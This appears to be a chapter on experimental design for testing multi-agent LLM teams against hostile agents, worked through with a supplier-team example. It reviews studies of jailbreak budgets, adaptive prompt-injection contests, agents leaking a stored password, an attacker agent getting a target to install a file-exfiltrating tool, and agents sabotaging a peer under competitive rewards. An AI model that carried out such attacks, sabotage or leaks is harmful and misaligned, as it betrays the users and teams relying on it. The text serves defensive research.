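Matching the number of agents is simple when both arms can have four. Studying team size itself is harder, because the share of hostile agents equals their number divided by the size of the team. Fixing any two of these fixes the third, so an experimenter can't change one alone:

- Going from one hostile agent in four to one in eight doubles the team and halves the hostile share.
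- Going from one in four to two in eight keeps the share at 25% but doubles both the team and the number of attackers.
- Going from one in eight to two in eight keeps the size fixed but doubles both the number and the share.

*Who's the Mole?* (2025) kept one hidden malicious agent in a decentralised coding team and increased the team from two agents to six. Accuracy fell from 0.56 with three agents to 0.31 with six, even though the malicious share of the team halved. This suggests that larger teams are more vulnerable, but they might also write worse code without an attacker, so the interpretation depends on a run without the attacker at each size. Larger teams also exchange more messages, and in a separate test with three agents, accuracy fell as the number of discussion rounds increased.

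In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), by contrast, attacks succeeded slightly less often as the group grew. The paper's system has several agents work on the same subtask and uses a rule to combine their answers. One plausible reason for the difference is that extra honest agents dilute a bad answer under such a rule, but in a free discussion the bad answer can mislead them too.

"The same attack" also becomes ambiguous when a team grows. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) kept "adversarial conditions" the same while increasing teams from three agents to twelve, and the hallucination rate without the paper's defence rose from 0.094 to 0.157. Keeping conditions the same could mean having one attacker in every team or making a third of each team attackers, and an experimenter has to choose.

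Other studies keep the team size fixed and increase the number of attackers. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) compromised one to three agents out of four, and *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) compromised up to four out of five. These tests show how many attackers a team of that size can withstand, but not whether the damage depends on the number of attackers or their share of the team.

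Testing every team size with every number of attackers, in a crossed grid, can help tell these apart. The success rates here are invented, and each loss is measured against the clean run with the same team size.

| Team size | No hostile agents | One hostile agent | Two hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 56% (loss of 24) | 32% (loss of 48) |
| 8 | 84% | 72% (loss of 12) | 60% (loss of 24) |

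One attacker in four does as much damage as two in eight, so in this example the loss depends on the share of attackers. If it depended on their number instead, both rows would show the same losses. Real results will probably fall between these two cases, and the analyst can describe them using any two of size, number and share, since those two determine the third.

Counting agents may also overstate the strength of the honest side. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. If six honest agents are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes, they may provide only as much independent evidence as two or three agents would against two hostile ones.

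### Replacing an agent or adding one

The grid keeps the team's size fixed by replacing honest agents with hostile ones, so each replacement removes an honest agent's work as well as adding an attacker. In the supplier team, the success rate among equals falls from 90% to 60% when the worker who checks delivery records is compromised. Suppose it falls only to 78% when that worker returns a blank report instead. Then losing the worker's contribution accounts for 12 points of the drop, and the false information accounts for the other 18.

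Adding a hostile sixth agent keeps all five honest workers but makes the team larger and gives it more messages to read, so the right baseline is a team with a sixth honest agent. Replacing an honest worker suits studies of compromised employees or software, while adding an agent suits studies of outsiders who join a group. The supplier experiment uses replacement because its attacker takes over an existing worker.

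Which agent turns hostile can matter as much as how many do. In the study of faulty agents, the researchers made two of AgentVerse's four agents faulty at once by rewriting their profiles. The team scored 14 on the maths problems when these were the solver and the critic, and 2 when they were the solver and the planner. The number and the share were the same in both cases. (With inserted errors, the corresponding scores were 14 and 12, a difference of one question.)

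### Group size without an attacker

Group size can change behaviour even when no agent is hostile. Flint, Aiello and colleagues used a coordination game called the naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026). In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "her" or "his". They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the group.

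The researchers tested 11 word pairs and four models: Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1. All agents in a group used the same model. Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated large groups instead. An agent's memory in this game has only 1,365 possible states, so they could record the model's probability of choosing each word in every state and draw the simulated agents' choices from those probabilities. They checked that the simulations closely matched groups of live agents.

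Larger groups were more predictable, but not in proportion to their size. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98% and groups of 1,000 essentially always. A straight line through the first two results would reach 100% at about 26 agents, yet groups of 100 were still slightly below it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

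In one case, group size reversed the agents' preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Comparing one agent with a group of four would not have shown this reversal. In an article by Quadir for City St George's, University of London, the study's senior author, Andrea Baronchelli, recommends testing a range of group sizes for this reason.

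This experiment had no attacker, no task beyond matching words and no structure to the conversations, so we can't use it to predict whether a larger supplier team would be more robust. It does show that results at two sizes don't reliably predict the result at a third. Experiments on more practical tasks also give irregular results. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that three agents outperformed five on one model. It compared teams of one, three, five and seven agents only on the 16 research tasks that supported at least seven. Using the same tasks for every team size keeps easy or hard tasks from favouring one size, but the result applies only to tasks that can occupy seven agents.

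### When "malicious" means a weaker model

A network is Byzantine fault tolerant if its members can reach a correct agreement even when some of them send false messages. Classical methods require fewer than a third of the members to be faulty, which means at most two out of seven. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested networks of seven language-model agents with one to six malicious members. They report that the networks stayed reliable on maths problems even with six.

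In the first experiment, the agents labelled malicious used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the normal agents used GPT-4o mini. In the published prompts, agents are instructed to give a helpful answer, so the malicious agents were weaker agents, not attackers. Going from one malicious agent to six therefore changed the number of weak agents, their share and the mix of models.

These weak agents were apparently often right. With six malicious agents out of seven, 63% to 71% of initial answers to the maths problems were correct, depending on the topology. If all six had been wrong, at most one in seven answers (14%) would have been correct. Even if the normal agent was always right, the malicious ones must have been right 57% to 67% of the time.

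This undermines the comparison with traditional agents, whose answers the researchers supplied directly. In most topologies, two of the seven traditional agents were malicious, and 71% of initial answers were correct. The two kinds of network therefore began with similar proportions of correct answers. The traditional networks reached the correct decision every time, while the language-model networks did so on 70% to 90% of problems.

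A second, harder experiment used two versions of Llama. Only one answer in seven was correct at the start, but a method that weights each agent by its measured confidence still brought the networks to the right decision on all ten problems. However, the researchers had chosen those problems because the stronger model does well on them and the weaker one does badly. A weak model that is wrong by accident may also show less confidence than an agent that deliberately gives wrong answers.

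A better design would separate the effects of ability and intent. The experimenter could use one model for all seven agents and give the hostile ones prepared false answers, then test honest agents built on the weaker model in separate runs.

### Rotating models through roles

Teams often mix models, and a model's role can then distort its measured robustness. Suppose any model repeats a false delivery record in 60% of runs as the drafter and 20% in any other role. Whichever model drafts will seem three times as susceptible as the others. The mixed town in *Emergence World* had this problem.

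A Latin square makes agent pools comparable by rotating the models so that each appears once in every role and once in every team. In this design, four models, A to D, rotate through the four roles in the supplier team, while the reviewer always uses the same model.

| Team | Planner | Price reader | Delivery checker | Drafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
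| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In the example, every model now averages (60 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 30%. This square also places each model immediately before each of the others exactly once, which helps if work passes from left to right. It needs four line-ups instead of all 24 possible orders. The experimenter would run each line-up many times.

The square suits outcomes measured separately for each agent, such as whether it repeats the false record. It can't rank the models by the team's final recommendation, because every team contains all four. It also works best when a model's strengths are similar across roles. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that these strengths may differ. On a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 when every agent was strong. The same mixture lowered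 the scores of OpenAI and Google teams.

To learn how one agent's model affects the whole team, an experimenter can instead vary a focal agent and keep its partners, the background agents, fixed. Suppose the reviewer is the focal agent, and these are invented attack success rates:

| Background agents | Reviewer on X | Reviewer on Y |
|---|---|---|
| All on X | 10% | 35% |
| All on Y | 20% | 50% |

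Changing all five agents from model X to model Y raises the rate by 40 points. Changing only the reviewer raises it by 25 points when its partners use X and by 30 when they use Y, so the reviewer's model accounts for most of the difference. Testing with more than one set of partners matters because an agent that does well among copies of itself may do badly with other models. When only one agent is changed, its partners' models, prompts and roles stay fixed, but their messages will still change in response to it.

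### Matching budgets, tools and permissions

Teams with identical models can still differ in how much work they do. Kim and colleagues tried to control this in 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same prompts and tools, and matched the total number of reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per trial.

| Architecture | Turns per trial | Success rate | Successes per 1,000 tokens | Implied tokens, relative to a single agent |
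|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 67.7 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 37.0% | 42.4 | 1.3 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7% | 23.9 | 2.9 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3% | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 13.6 | 4.8 |

If all architectures had used the same number of tokens, their successes per token would differ by the same proportion as their success rates. Hybrid teams would then have 3% fewer successes per token than the single agent, but they have 80% fewer. The matching therefore seems to have covered reasoning tokens but not everything the agents read and wrote. The number of agents isn't quite matched either, since the paper defines a centralised team as the workers plus a coordinator, and a decentralised team as the workers alone. The supplier experiment avoids this difference by making the existing planner the coordinator.

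Matching token budgets also affects the result. A budget of 4,800 tokens gives a single agent about 670 tokens per turn but a hybrid team about 110, because the team takes more turns. On a planning benchmark, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to coordination using up a fixed budget. This comparison is useful to a builder with a fixed budget, but a builder who would let a team use more tokens might see a smaller loss.

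Team size raises the same problem. An experimenter who doubles the number of agents can hold either the total budget or the budget per agent constant, but not both. If agents can use as much as they need, neither stays constant. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), total token use kept rising as teams grew, while use per agent fell until teams had about eight members and then rose.

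Permissions need similar care. If only the coordinator can send out the final recommendation, a compromised worker may do less harm because it lacks that permission, whatever the topology. But giving every agent the coordinator's power to block messages would remove part of what makes it a coordinator. A sensible rule is to match whatever the builder would keep the same when switching arrangements, and let the rest vary. For the supplier team, this gives:

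| Feature | Same in both arms | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Five agents, one model, the same jobs | The planner's added duties as coordinator |
| Attacker | The delivery checker, replaced by a hostile agent | How far its messages travel |
| Tools | Each worker's search tools and documents | None |
| Permissions | The reviewer releases the recommendation | Who can write directly to colleagues and shared notes |
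| Model calls | A limit of 200 | The number of calls actually used |

An extra arm can show how much of the coordinator's benefit comes from additional work. Suppose that under attack the equals use 100 calls and succeed in 60% of runs, while the coordinated team uses 160 calls and succeeds in 70%. In a third arm, the equals must make another 60 calls to recheck documents, much as the solo-writing control matched the number of calls used in conversation. If that arm succeeds in 64% of runs, extra checking alone raises success by four points, and the coordinator adds six more at the same number of calls. The coordinator's total effect on attacked runs is still the full ten points.

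## Specifying the attack and its control condition

Two teams can have identical agents, tools and budgets and still face different attacks. Suppose the compromised worker in the team of equals sends one false delivery record, while the compromised worker under the coordinator sends several and rewords them after each rejection. The experiment then compares two attacks as well as two team structures. The attack is part of the treatment, so the designer needs to specify it in as much detail as the teams.

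### What to fix and report

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two attack success rates can be compared. Their main example is jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They argue that a success rate has a clear meaning only within a threat model, which specifies what counts as success and the attacker's possible goals, resources, information and constraints. Comparing rates from mismatched threat models is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

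For the supplier team, the specification could look like this:

| Item | Choice for the supplier team |
|---|---|
| Goal | The team recommends one named, unacceptable supplier |
| Access | The delivery checker's messages and notes, and nothing else |
| Knowledge | The agents' roles, tools and arrangement, but not their private instructions |
| Attacker model | One version of one model, with published instructions and a prepared false record |
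| Timing | Starts with the run and leaves nothing behind for the next one |
| Attempts | One false record and at most three follow-up messages |
| Adaptation | The attacker may answer colleagues' questions but learns nothing from earlier runs |

Papers often leave out the timing of an attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) separates attacks that take effect within one model call or session from slower ones, such as a false memory that influences a later session. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the slower kinds. A team of agents that keeps its notes between jobs could therefore do well on all of these benchmarks and still be easy to poison over a month.

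### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose an attack works in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

One paper could report 5% and another 64% for the same attack on the same team.

A reader can't reliably convert the average success rate per attempt into the success rate over 20 attempts, because an average of 5% can hide large differences between scenarios. If the attack always works in one scenario out of 20 and never in the rest, it succeeds at least once in 5% of scenarios after 20 attempts at each. If it works 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, that figure is about 44%. Running all the attempts and reporting the cumulative success rate after each one is therefore better.

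Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG on 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request, using 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one for scoring. GCG got a single response. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

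Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the first method on two versions of Llama 2, an old model. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. Higher temperatures lowered the chance for many requests but raised it slightly for others that had almost never worked, and those requests then succeeded when sampled repeatedly. In a further test, they sent 160 harmful requests unaltered, 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in another study had reached 88% with a similar number of tries, although a different judge scored the responses.

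The control condition needs as many tries as the attack. Suppose an experimenter gives an attacker 20 runs against the team of equals and counts the team as broken if any run ends in a bad recommendation. Without an attack, that team makes a bad recommendation in 10% of runs, so it has an 88% chance of making at least one in 20 runs.

Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared a method that rewrites a request repeatedly with one that wraps it in a fictional story. On the model Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the story method was limited to one. When both could generate up to five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The change also cut rewriting from five searches to one, so Nguyen and colleagues don't attribute the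 reversal to the number of responses alone. They add that equal numbers of responses can take very different amounts of computation.

The way a team is organized may affect how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each false message has an independent 5% chance of misleading the drafter, and the compromised worker gets 12 messages through to the drafter in a team of equals but four under a coordinator. The attack then succeeds in 46% of runs among equals and 19% under the coordinator, even though each message is equally persuasive in both. This gap is part of the coordinator's total effect, but a test of whether coordinated agents are harder to persuade must use the same number of messages in both arms.

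### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker delivers the same prepared text in every run, so neither arm faces a better-worded attack. But a team may resist one wording and fail against another, so testing only one can make the team look more robust than it would be against a real opponent.

An adaptive attacker changes its approach in response to the team's replies, so the two arms may receive quite different messages. This doesn't confound the comparison as long as both arms face the same attacker model with the same instructions and budget, because the treatment is then the attacker's whole procedure and not its exact words. But the result also depends on the attacker's skills, which may suit one arrangement better than the other.

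*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence here on how much adaptation matters. It uses 21 scenarios in which one model tries to manipulate another, for example by slipping instructions into an email that the defender has to assess. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five contests per scenario for every pairing, or 945 in total. The defenders were single models without tools, so the study doesn't show how teams would fare.

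Only three of the 945 attacks succeeded in the first round, but 108 had succeeded by the fifteenth, and the total was still rising. The order of the two strongest defenders also depended on the cutoff. After ten rounds, Opus had lost 23 contests and GPT-5.4 had lost 21. After fifteen, Opus had lost 25 and GPT-5.4 had lost 30, though chance could easily explain either gap.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the rise. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history also had 15 attempts but never succeeded. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 in the other two, so the benefit of history seems to depend on which model is attacking.

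The main experiment shows a similar dependence on the attacker. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate over 105 contests.

| Attacker | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini look equally robust as defenders when GPT-5.4 is the attacker, but Gemini looks more than three times as vulnerable when Gemini is the attacker. Averaged over defenders, the attack success rate ranges from 5.4% to 16.8% depending on the attacker, which is slightly wider than the range across defenders (7.9% to 16.8%). A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker is unskilled, because models sometimes refuse to write attacks.

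Instructions to the attacker can matter even more than the choice of model. In one test, Opus's success rate as the attacker was 57% when its instructions correctly described a defender with no memory of earlier rounds, but 4% against the same defenders when the instructions wrongly described a continuing conversation. An experimenter who wrote attack instructions for a team of equals and used them against a coordinated team as well could easily make the coordinated team look robust.

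The averages also hide opposite weaknesses. When a coding assistant had a previous user's password in its context, Opus revealed the password in nine of 15 contests, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each did so once. When an author's reply to reviewers contained forged scores, Gemini accepted the paper in eight of 15 contests and the others never did. Jain and colleagues chose these two comparisons after seeing the first results, which tends to exaggerate the differences, but new contests confirmed both. Opus revealed the password in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three. Gemini accepted the paper with forged scores in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

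Most of the other scenario-level results rest on five contests per pairing. When none of the five succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still reaches 43%. Jain and colleagues warn against treating such zeros as guarantees of robustness, or differences in success counts as a general ranking of models.

Researchers sometimes save an adaptive attacker's successful messages and use them as a fixed attack. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests. The messages worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 12% of trials against the other two models. Messages that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 also succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had succeeded against Gemini did so against GPT-5.4 in six of 114.

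So in the supplier experiment, a false record refined against the team of equals would probably give the coordinated team an unfair advantage. The designer could write the records without testing them on either team, or use equal numbers developed against each. A sensible plan is to use these fixed records for the main comparison and then run a separate experiment with an adaptive attacker, using at least two attacker models. If the coordinator helps against fixed records but not against adaptive attackers, it may only be blocking familiar wording.

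### Separating hostility from disturbance

An attack also disturbs a team of agents in ways unrelated to its hostile intent. It may add text to read, use up model calls or introduce a mistake that a benign agent could have made. A comparison with clean runs combines these effects with those of the hostile intent, but extra control arms can separate them.

The control should resemble the attack in everything but the feature under study. A harmless extra agent should send as many messages as the attacker would, and a neutral message should match the hostile one in length and position. An honest but mistaken agent is a stricter control. It receives the same false record as the hostile agent but believes it, so it passes the record on and then accepts correction, while the hostile agent defends the record.

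These invented success rates show what such controls could reveal about the supplier team. The neutral note and the false record are equally long.

| What the delivery checker contributes | Equals | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| A correct record | 90% | 85% |
| A correct record and a long neutral note | 86% | 84% |
| A false record from an honest, mistaken agent | 72% | 78% |
| A false record from a hostile agent | 60% | 70% |

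Among equals, the 30-point loss consists of four points from the extra text, 14 from the false information and 12 from the agent's hostility. Under the coordinator, the same three sources account for one, six and eight points of the 15-point loss. The coordinator's 15-point advantage therefore consists of three points for handling clutter, eight for catching errors and only four for resisting a hostile agent. It is fair to say that this coordinator makes the team more robust to attack, but most of the benefit would also appear in a company that nobody ever attacks.

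If a hostile agent can only paste in prepared text, it is indistinguishable from a mistaken agent. The experiment then measures the effect of false information, whoever supplied it, and the paper should describe the result that way.

Extra arms require many more runs. By the earlier formula, detecting the four-point difference in the effect of hostility would take about 4,000 runs per cell. A designer who can't do that many should choose the control that rules out the most plausible alternative explanation. For a long attack message, that control is probably the neutral note.

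Studies of defences need such controls too. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling defenders to distrust late additions that contradict the main text, and successful attacks fell from 110 in 270 contests to 70. Their control had no added paragraph, rather than a neutral one, so any extra text might have helped. The results make this unlikely, because attacks that used forged authority fell from 13 successes in 45 to none in one scenario and from ten to none in another, while thefts of the stored password stayed at 18.

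The most precise control for text is a minimal pair, two passages that differ in a single feature. For the supplier team, one record could list a firm's on-time delivery rate as 67% and the other as 97%. The records have the same length, format and tone, so only the delivery rate differs.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, used minimal pairs to study the effect of stated confidence. They gave five models from 2024 true and false claims in two versions, one hedged ("results suggest") and one confident ("results prove"). Both versions had the same content and system prompt, and their lengths differed by no more than 5%. The models rejected 14.5% of the hedged true claims and 6.8% of the confident ones. For false claims, the error rates were almost equal, at 43.1% for the hedged version and 45.7% for the confident one.

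The design is excellent, but the sample is small. Working back from the percentages, the models made about ten errors on 69 hedged true claims and five on 73 confident ones. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 account for the entire increase, with about four errors each on hedged claims and one each on confident ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference, and Qwen2.5 showed a small difference in the opposite direction. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents systematically penalise honest uncertainty, but five extra errors are weak evidence for that, even with a test designed for paired data (McNemar's).

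### Checking that the treatment took hold

Telling an agent to be hostile doesn't guarantee that it will be. In one simulation of democratic decision-making, ten agents voted for 30 rounds on how to invest shared resources. The experimenters told some of them to run the resources down while appearing reasonable, and varied the hostile share from zero to 90%. The group's decisions broke down only when that share was very high. However, the hostile agents had drifted towards cooperation despite their instructions, so this result may not show that voting is robust. Even in a group where most agents were told to be hostile, far fewer may have acted that way.

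Drift can also bias a comparison if it differs between arms. Suppose an attack, when carried out, lowers either supplier team's score by 30 points. The compromised worker carries out the attack in 95% of runs among equals, but in only 60% under the coordinator, whose requests for cooperation lead the model to abandon its hostile role. The measured losses are 28.5 and 18 points, so the coordinator appears to reduce the loss by 10.5 points. A human attacker controlling the worker would not be so easily persuaded to cooperate, and the benefit would disappear.

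The experimenter can detect this by recording, for every run, whether the hostile agent sent the false record and whether it later withdrew it. Runs in which the agent never sent the record, or withdrew it, should stay in the main analysis, because dropping them would bring back the selection problem from the section on estimands. The pilot is the time to fix an attacker that does not follow through, by improving its instructions or giving it prepared text.

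An attack has no effect if its material never reaches the target. Zhan and colleagues also set a trap for agents doing literature reviews, using fake papers that cite one another in circles. Llama 3 entered the trap in only 5.6% of runs, by far the lowest rate of the five models, but it rarely used its research tools properly. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only eight of 450 runs, and it was trapped in seven of those eight. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such an agent as untested instead of robust.

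But their measure of engagement is too strict to measure exposure. GPT-4o satisfied it in only 201 of 448 runs yet entered the trap in about 424, so more than 200 runs counted as unengaged were exposed to the attack. A better check would record contact with the hostile material, such as whether the drafter opened the false delivery record.

The control condition needs checking as well. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) studied when an ordinary agent will sabotage a peer. Two copies of a model each prepared a software release, and each had permission to cancel the other's work but was not assigned to touch it. Under the competitive reward, an agent received 50 points plus half the difference between its own score and its peer's. An agent scoring zero against a peer's 100 would therefore get nothing, but would get 50 if it ruined the peer's release. Under the independent reward,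 only the agent's own score was supposed to count, so sabotage should have gained it nothing.

The original prompt for the independent condition told agents that their reward depended on both scores, so the control group received part of the treatment. Kanchi corrected the prompt and ran a factorial experiment, which tested every combination of three factors: the type of reward, whether the prompt listed sabotage among the available actions, and whether it stated what sabotage would achieve. Each combination had 52 runs per model.

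| Sabotage listed in the prompt | Reward | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result not stated | Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result not stated | Competitive | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Result stated | Independent | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Result stated | Competitive | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the prompt didn't list sabotage, no agent attempted it under either reward, although the tool was still available. Some of GLM-5's zeros there are weak evidence, because the model returned empty text in about 30% of calls in two of those cells. When the prompt listed sabotage without stating its result, the rate under the corrected control was 0 of 52 for all three models. Competition clearly raised the rate for Sonnet 4.5, but the increases for the other two could be due to chance after correction for multiple tests. When the prompt stated the result, two of the models still attempted sabotage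 a few times under the independent reward.

Kanchi used an automatic comparison to confirm that prompts were identical except for the paragraph meant to vary. Such a comparison can't catch a mistake inside that paragraph. A simple test is to give the prompt to a separate copy of the model before the experiment and ask the copy what its reward depends on. That copy should not take part in the experiment, because the question might change how it behaves.

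## Assigning, pairing and running the trials

With the teams, the attack and its controls all specified, an experimenter can still bias the comparison by running the arms at different times or by throwing away the wrong failed runs. A procedure that prevents both has five steps:

1. List every planned run in a file, with its scenario, arm and settings.
2. Divide the list into short blocks of time, each with one run from every arm, and have a computer shuffle the order within each block.
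3. Rehearse the procedure, then freeze the code, prompts and scenarios.
4. Carry out the runs in the listed order.
5. Record every attempt, including those that crash.

### A schedule for the supplier team

Every purchasing scenario goes through all four arms of the supplier experiment, so one block can hold the four runs of one scenario. If a run takes about 20 minutes, the first blocks might look like this:

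| Block | Start | Scenario | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | Centrifuge | Coordinator, attacked | Equals, clean | Equals, attacked | Coordinator, clean |
| 2 | Monday 10:30 | Microscope | Equals, clean | Coordinator, clean | Coordinator, attacked | Equals, attacked |
| 3 | Monday 12:00 | Freezer | Equals, attacked | Coordinator, attacked | Equals, clean | Coordinator, clean |

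The shuffle matters even within 90 minutes, because if the equals always went first, they might use up part of the provider's hourly allowance before the coordinated team ran. Shuffling all 932 runs without blocks would also be fair on average, but in a smaller experiment one arm could by chance get most of its runs late in the study.

### When the model changes during the study

At this pace, 233 blocks take about 15 days of continuous running, and a model rented from a provider may not stay the same for 15 days. Suppose the experimenter runs the arms one after another instead, in the order equals clean, equals attacked, coordinator clean, coordinator attacked. Before the last arm starts, the provider updates the model, which makes it more suspicious of false records and raises success under attack by ten points. The coordinated team now scores 80% under attack instead of 70%, and the difference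 between the losses becomes

(90 − 60) − (85 − 80) = 25 percentage points

instead of 15. With blocks, a quarter of the runs in both attacked arms would come after the update. Both attacked rates would rise by 2.5 points, and the difference would stay at 15.

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested whether warning labels protect agents from hostile messages sent by other agents. The attacker asked its target to install a tool, which then sent a secret file back. The weak label stated only that the message came through a channel between agents, while the strong one added an instruction to treat it as untrusted. The main experiment crossed the two labels with two versions of the attack, one of which was disguised as a message from the user, in 1,200 runs on three scaffolds and five models. Han ran these four conditions group by group and acknowledges that changes over time could have confounded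 them.

The unlabelled baseline, which Han measured in an earlier study and again for this one, shows how large such changes can be. On the scaffold OpenClaw, the share of attacks that obtained the file rose from 35% to 73% between the two measurements, although the attack and the scaffold were nominally the same. The weak label's apparent effect on OpenClaw was smaller, a fall from 73% to 49%. Han lists silent updates by the providers, a lower token limit for one model and differences in the make-up of the old baseline as possible causes of the rise.

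Han then ran a control experiment in a single day, randomly interleaving unlabelled and weakly labelled runs in ten blocks. The weak label reduced successful attacks by 7 percentage points on OpenClaw and 13 on Claude Code, compared with 24 and 36 in the separate batches. Han concludes that the direction of the effect is real but that its size partly reflects differences between the batches. The control is too small to establish either point, because with 30 runs per arm on each scaffold, neither reduction is statistically significant. The 95% intervals extend up to about 27 and 36 points, so the original estimates could also be roughly right.

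Timing is a less likely explanation for some of the study's other effects. On Claude Code, the strong label cut the attack success rate from 68% to 2%, a much larger change than the 11 points by which the baseline moved between the two studies. In another experiment, targets gave in at least partly to 81% of attacks when their memory recorded that they had carried out the same request before, compared with 6% when it recorded a refusal. The comparison with no memory (40%) is weaker because Han took those runs from the main experiment instead of repeating them. Taking a clean baseline from an earlier paper carries the same risk that timing may explain part of the difference.

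Changing the model can also reverse an effect. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave single agents a simulated hacking task that required them to find a piece of information and use it later. Some agents received a hint about which services used which communication protocol, and others received an uninformative message of the same length. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the hint raised the share of runs that found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint lowered it from 98.9% to 79.1%.

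If a provider had swapped the first model for the second under the same name, after all the runs with the hint and before all the runs without it, the experimenter would have compared 95.4% with 98.9% and concluded that the hint did almost nothing. If the swap had come halfway through a blocked schedule, the rates would have been about 87% with the hint and 82% without. Those rates are a fair average over the two models, and comparing early blocks with late ones would have revealed the reversal in the hint's effect. A silent update will usually be much smaller than a jump between generations, but the experimenter cannot know how small.

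Experimenters can also change the model themselves without noticing. In the DeepSeek part of their study of conversation and personality tests, Zheng and colleagues requested "deepseek-chat" for the runs with conversation and "deepseek-v4-flash" for the runs with briefs alone. They did not record which model versions produced the responses, so any difference between the two sets of runs could come from the model instead of the conversation. This does not affect their main results, which came from a Qwen model on their own server.

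The best protection against a model changing during the study is to use one whose weights the experimenter can download and keep. With a rented model, the experimenter can request a dated version, if there is one, and save any identifier returned with each response. This often isn't enough. Of Han's five models, only one returned a fingerprint (a code that identifies the provider's configuration), and only one other could be fixed to a dated version. The experimenter can also check the clean runs of the equals, which appear in every block. If their success rate jumps partway through the study, something has probably changed.

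### Continuing every arm from the same start

Blocks deal with differences between days, but two runs on the same afternoon can also start differently by chance. Otterson (2026) measured how much this matters in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, a study of automated software testing. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a set of tests for a program. Separate software then planted small defects, called mutants, and counted how many the tests caught, or "killed". In some arms a second model, the critic, saw the surviving mutants and wrote more tests to kill them, for up to four rounds.

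In the first experiment, Claude wrote a new set of initial tests for each arm. Across four programs, the arm with a Claude critic killed 105 mutants that the arm without a critic missed, and missed none that the other arm killed. But the arm with the critic might have started with better tests. Five sets of initial tests written later for one of the programs, with the same model and prompt, killed 29, 32, 35, 36 and 45 of its 69 mutants. In the first experiment, the arm without the critic killed 36 of that program's mutants and the arm with it killed 68. Better initial tests could explain part of this gap but hardly all of it, so the size of the critic's effect is less certain than its existence.

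The five draws have a standard deviation of about six mutants, so the difference between two independent starts has a standard deviation of about 8.5. A critic that added only four or five kills would be very hard to detect with one run per arm.

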